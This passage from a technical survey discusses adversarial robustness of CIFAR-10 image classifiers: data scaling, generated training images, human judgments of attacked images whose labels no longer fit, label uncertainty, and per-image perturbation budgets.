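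On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.16 points for each tenfold increase in training data, but networks trained on more data were usually larger too. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, and a tenfold increase in network size for 12.53. Accounting for network size reduces the estimated effect of going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images from about 13 points to about 2.

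The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many images were nearly as robust. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that careful selection can matter more than quantity. But the models also differed in design and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of selection.

These results are consistent with the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues. In adversarial training, PGD turns every additional image into a new attacked example, so more data trains the network to resist small worst-case changes, which ordinary training on more photographs does not do. Resistance to colour shifts and overlaid patterns is also a different property from accuracy under AutoAttack, and an ordinary network can have some of that resistance while its AutoAttack accuracy is zero.

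### Do generated images include rare cases?

Generated images may raise average accuracy without helping with the rare kinds of image that adversarial training tends to memorise. Suppose only one of the 50,000 training photographs shows a frog from below. A generator that matched the training set's proportions would produce about 20 such pictures in a million and 6,000 in 300 million. But it would have only one photograph to learn from, so the 6,000 pictures may be slight variations of it. The generator may also produce no such pictures. FID would hardly reveal this, because it compares whole sets of images and one picture in 50,000 has almost no effect on it.

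Some evidence suggests that generated images tend to be easy cases. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and they connect it with their own measurement. When they kept only the directions in which a network's features varied most, a network trained with generated images needed 11 directions to retain 99% of its clean accuracy, while one trained without them needed 14. They suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated images work. Filtering can strengthen the tendency towards easy images, since keeping only the fifth with the highest classifier scores probably removes many unusual ones.

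Wang and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their training curves. Accuracy on the training images fell as they added more generated ones, and they infer that some of the generated images are difficult to classify under attack. Accuracy may instead have fallen only because the network had too many images to memorise. The two findings are also compatible, because an image that is easy to recognise when unaltered can still be easy to attack.

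Generated images also resemble one another more than real ones do. Rebuffi and colleagues found that 58% of diffusion images were closest to another diffusion image, compared with 41% for the web photographs that Carmon and colleagues selected. They used an older diffusion model, and newer ones may produce more varied images.

On TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, the benefit of generated images depended heavily on the generator's training data. Robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images and 23.40% with a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet. When Wang and colleagues used a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet set, it rose to 31.30%. The share of generated images in each batch also differed, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points. The second generator was trained on many more photographs of the same classes,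 so its images could include variety missing from the small training set.

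## Errors that more data cannot remove

The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited perfect images. To find out why, they looked at the attacked images that fooled their best network. People could not classify many of these images correctly either, because the attack had changed what the picture seemed to show.

### Asking people to classify attacked images

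AutoAttack had found errors on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked version of each of these images, then the clean version, and marked their confidence as low or high each time. They worked at their own pace over several days. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, classified the attacked versions too.

On average, the three people chose the original label for about 1,675 of the attacked images, or 64%. This was 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions, and each person's accuracy dropped by at least 21%. GPT-4 chose the original label for 1,160 images, or 44%.

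To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues added the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly under attack:

$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}\approx 90.46\%$$

The participants never saw those 7,371 images, so the estimate assumes that people would classify all of them correctly. If people got 2% of them wrong, human accuracy would be 89.0%. The estimate also doesn't measure how well people resist attacks, because AutoAttack optimizes its changes to fool the network. Changes optimized to fool people might lower their accuracy more.

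### Images whose label no longer fits

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer visibly shows the object named by its label. In one case, the attack made a picture of a horse look like a dog. The network reasonably classified the altered picture as a dog, but the benchmark counted this as an error because the label was still "horse".

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants gave the same wrong answer, as with the horse. The rest showed no clear object.

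The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, although the paper often gives the figure as roughly 10%. The larger figure is the average person's error rate, which also includes mistakes on valid images. The paper's accuracies imply that the average person made about 954 errors, 626 on invalid images and 328 on images that someone else had recognised.

### What a study of three people can establish

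With so few participants, all from the research team, the count of invalid images depends heavily on who took part and on the rule for judging validity. Adding a fifth participant under the same rule could only lower the count. Some images without a recognisable object probably passed as valid through lucky guesses. If four participants guess at random among ten classes, at least two will be right about 5% of the time, or 26% of the time if they can narrow the choice to four animals.

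Some images were hard to classify before any attack. The reported drops in accuracy imply that the participants also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions. The network already misclassified 632 of the 2,629 clean images, and AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged. The study does not report how many of the invalid images were among these 632.

Larger experiments support the finding that small changes to an image can alter what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs to paid online workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories. When the changes came from an attack on an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Changes of the same size from an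 attack on an ordinary network had little effect.

Invalid images may become more common as networks improve, because an attacker has to alter the visible object to fool a robust network. But Gaziv and colleagues allowed changes with an ℓ2 size of 30, about two and a half times the maximum possible in images of that size under a per-pixel limit of 8/255. Their experiment supports this mechanism but provides little evidence of how often it occurs on CIFAR-10.

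There is less evidence at 8/255 itself. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that, choosing from a short list of classes, misclassified two attacked images in the same way as the model.

### The match with the scaling law

The human estimate of 90.46% is very close to the scaling law's limit of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for both, but the match is partly luck. The 90% limit comes from only one of their fits. Another has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy under the same conversion. The human figure could also easily shift by a point or two.

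The two limits also describe different things, because the scaling law's limit applies to one training method and the human figure comes from images that AutoAttack produced against one particular network. AutoAttack would have produced different images against a network with 90% robust accuracy.

Human accuracy is not a strict ceiling for a network either, because a network can score well by ignoring changes that people notice. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered 100 handwritten digits, within a budget of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that people would read a different digit. They tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy at that budget. Its answers matched the original labels on 96% of the altered digits, but the labels people now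 gave on only 63%.

The standard test counts such answers as correct and stable, although a person would call many of them wrong. More training data could therefore make a network insensitive to real changes in the object and so raise its robust accuracy above the human score.

The same failure occurs on CIFAR-10 with larger changes. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered photographs until they looked like coloured noise, yet the networks kept their original predictions with almost full confidence. Adversarial training did not prevent this. The result concerns images far outside the usual budget, with changes up to about nine times the 8/255 limit, and the human test had only five participants.

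### Label uncertainty

People can also disagree about an image that nobody has attacked. Zhang and Evans measured this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, using CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They define an image's label uncertainty as:

$$u = 1 - p_{\text{official}} + p_{\text{rival}}$$

Here p_official is the share of people who chose the image's official label, and p_rival is the share who chose the most popular other label. Suppose the official label is "cat", and of 50 people, 30 choose "cat", 15 choose "dog" and 5 choose "frog". The uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. It is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label.

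More than 80% of the test images have an uncertainty score below 0.1, and the average over all test images is also below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassify without an attack have an average score between 0.17 and 0.23. This average rises as networks become more accurate.

Like other hard examples, images that people label differently usually contain only weak evidence for their official label. Sometimes the official label is wrong. If a picture of a frog is labeled "ship", a good network may predict "frog" for every perturbation within the budget. This counts as a wrong but stable prediction, so bad labels can inflate robust inaccuracy as well as robust error.

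An average of about 0.2 is still low on a scale that runs to 2, so disagreement cannot explain most errors. The abstention experiment described earlier points the same way. Declining the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels raised robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%, which is close to the most that any choice of 200 images could achieve:

$$\frac{5{,}950}{9{,}800}\approx 60.7\%$$

Reaching this maximum would require all 200 images to be robust errors. Label uncertainty therefore identifies errors very well, but even a perfect choice of 200 would leave 3,850 robust errors.

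Unlike abstention on unstable predictions, this rule requires several people to label every new image, so a deployed system could not use it directly. Zhang and Evans also tried to find doubtful labels automatically, but the images their method selected did not match those that people found doubtful.

Label uncertainty also differs from invalidity because people labelled the clean images, not the attacked ones. An image of a horse that everyone recognises has zero label uncertainty, but an attack may still make the horse look like a dog.

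### How much of the 26% error is invalid?

Subtracting 10% for invalid images from the leading network's 26.29% robust error gives the real error, about 16%, only if every invalid image is also one of the network's errors. The table shows how much the result depends on this overlap. The last two rows assume 1,000 invalid images for illustration.

| Images removed from the test | Errors left | Images left | Robust error |
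|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,629 | 10,000 | 26.3% |
| The 727 judged invalid | 1,902 | 9,273 | 20.5% |
| 1,000, all of them errors | 1,629 | 9,000 | 18.1% |
| 1,000, spread evenly over the test set | 2,366 | 9,000 | 26.3% |

If all 1,000 were errors, they would account for 38% of the network's robust error, but if they were spread evenly, removing them would not change the error rate.

All 727 images are network errors because the participants looked only at images the network got wrong. They account for 27.7% of the robust error, and removing them raises robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack may also have invalid versions within the perturbation budget, on which the network kept the original label.

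Removing the 727 invalid images also raises estimated human accuracy, from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between people and the network barely changes, going from 16.8 to 17.0 points. Invalid images therefore help explain why a perfect score may be out of reach, but not why the network does worse than people. The 1,902 valid errors are on images that someone could still recognise.

### Restricting attacks to valid images

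Bartoldson and colleagues propose that people identify invalid images so that benchmarks can exclude them. They also call for attacks that produce only valid images. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a framework for human evaluation of adversarial examples that have no fixed perturbation limit. But human checks are slow, and the attack produces different images for each new network.

An automatic check would need a better measure of change than the largest shift in a colour value. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose one called projected displacement. It measures how far a change δ moves an image x towards another class:

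$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Each u is a direction, estimated from the training images, that leads to another class, and g is how far the image can move in that direction before its true label changes. Suppose a picture of a horse becomes a dog after moving 20 units in one direction. A change that covers 5 of those units scores 0.25. Random noise with a total size of 20 is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so it typically covers about 0.4 of those units and scores about 0.02. The measure can therefore allow heavy noise while excluding a smaller change that alters the object.

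A similarity measure built from training images depends on how well those images represent the ways one class can turn into another. An attack might turn an image into a convincing dog by changing it in a direction that no training image suggests. Measures that use a neural network to compute similarity have a different weakness, since attackers can fool that network too.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that no easy solution exists in general, because building a suitable distance measure is as hard as solving the classification task. If a measure always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, a program could classify any new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

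### Budgets for individual images

A less ambitious fix keeps the usual measure of a change's size but varies the perturbation budget from image to image. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. In one of their examples, a change within this budget can make a bird look like a deer. Training a network to label every image within that budget "bird" would teach it to misclassify some deer.

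The method adjusts each training image's perturbation budget after every pass through the data. The budget grows if the network withstands a slightly larger attack and shrinks if the network fails at the current budget. On a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26% and lowered robust accuracy from 42.36% to 41.16% under a 1,000-step PGD attack at the usual 8/255. Clean error, which sets the lower limit on robust error, fell by four points, but boundary error rose by more than five.

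Many images that received small budgets were also ambiguous to people. But the rule sets budgets only by the network's failures, whatever their cause. Liu and colleagues found that it gives hard examples smaller budgets, which keeps the network from fitting them. That may be useful in training, where fitting hard examples can cause robust overfitting, but using the same rule in a test would leave out the attacks the network handles worst.

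### Softer labels

Attacks during training can also produce invalid images. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step PGD attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the training label remained "horse". *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues more generally that changing an image while keeping its label introduces label errors, even if the original label was right.

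Soft labels represent some of this doubt. *CAT* (2020) combines them with individual budgets and softens each label in proportion to the image's budget. Hard examples tend to get small budgets, so their labels stay fairly confident. DPLS, the method of Lee and colleagues, instead keeps the full budget for hard examples and softens their labels most. Both approaches reduce the pressure on the model to make confident predictions on heavily altered hard images, but the benchmark still accepts only the original label.

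Data augmentation may help with the opposite failure, in which a network ignores a real change. When Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted MNIST digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often on test digits that had been altered to look like a different digit. Networks trained against large perturbations still did worse on these altered digits than an undefended network.

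### How a changed test could hide real failures

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so removing them could only raise its score. A fairer check would include attacked images that the network classified correctly and use new participants who did not know the network's answers. It would also have to be repeated for every network, because the attacked images differ from one network to another.

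Whether to exclude an invalid image depends on what the classifier is for, because the image may also be a successful attack. If someone alters a photograph of a horse so that people see a dog and the network labels it "dog", the label is wrong for a system that must identify what was in front of the camera, but right for one that must describe the picture as it now looks.

Networks also do badly in other tests on images that people can still recognise. Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people photographs overlaid with geometric patterns, using 25 images at each level of difficulty. The people stayed above 93% accuracy at every level, while many networks did much worse.

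In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet networks gave different answers, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four networks used to create the pictures agreed with people about half the time, but the design guarantees an average of one half because exactly one network in each pair can match a person's choice. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

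These pictures lie outside the perturbation budget around any real photograph, so removing invalid images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark would not affect them. Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.
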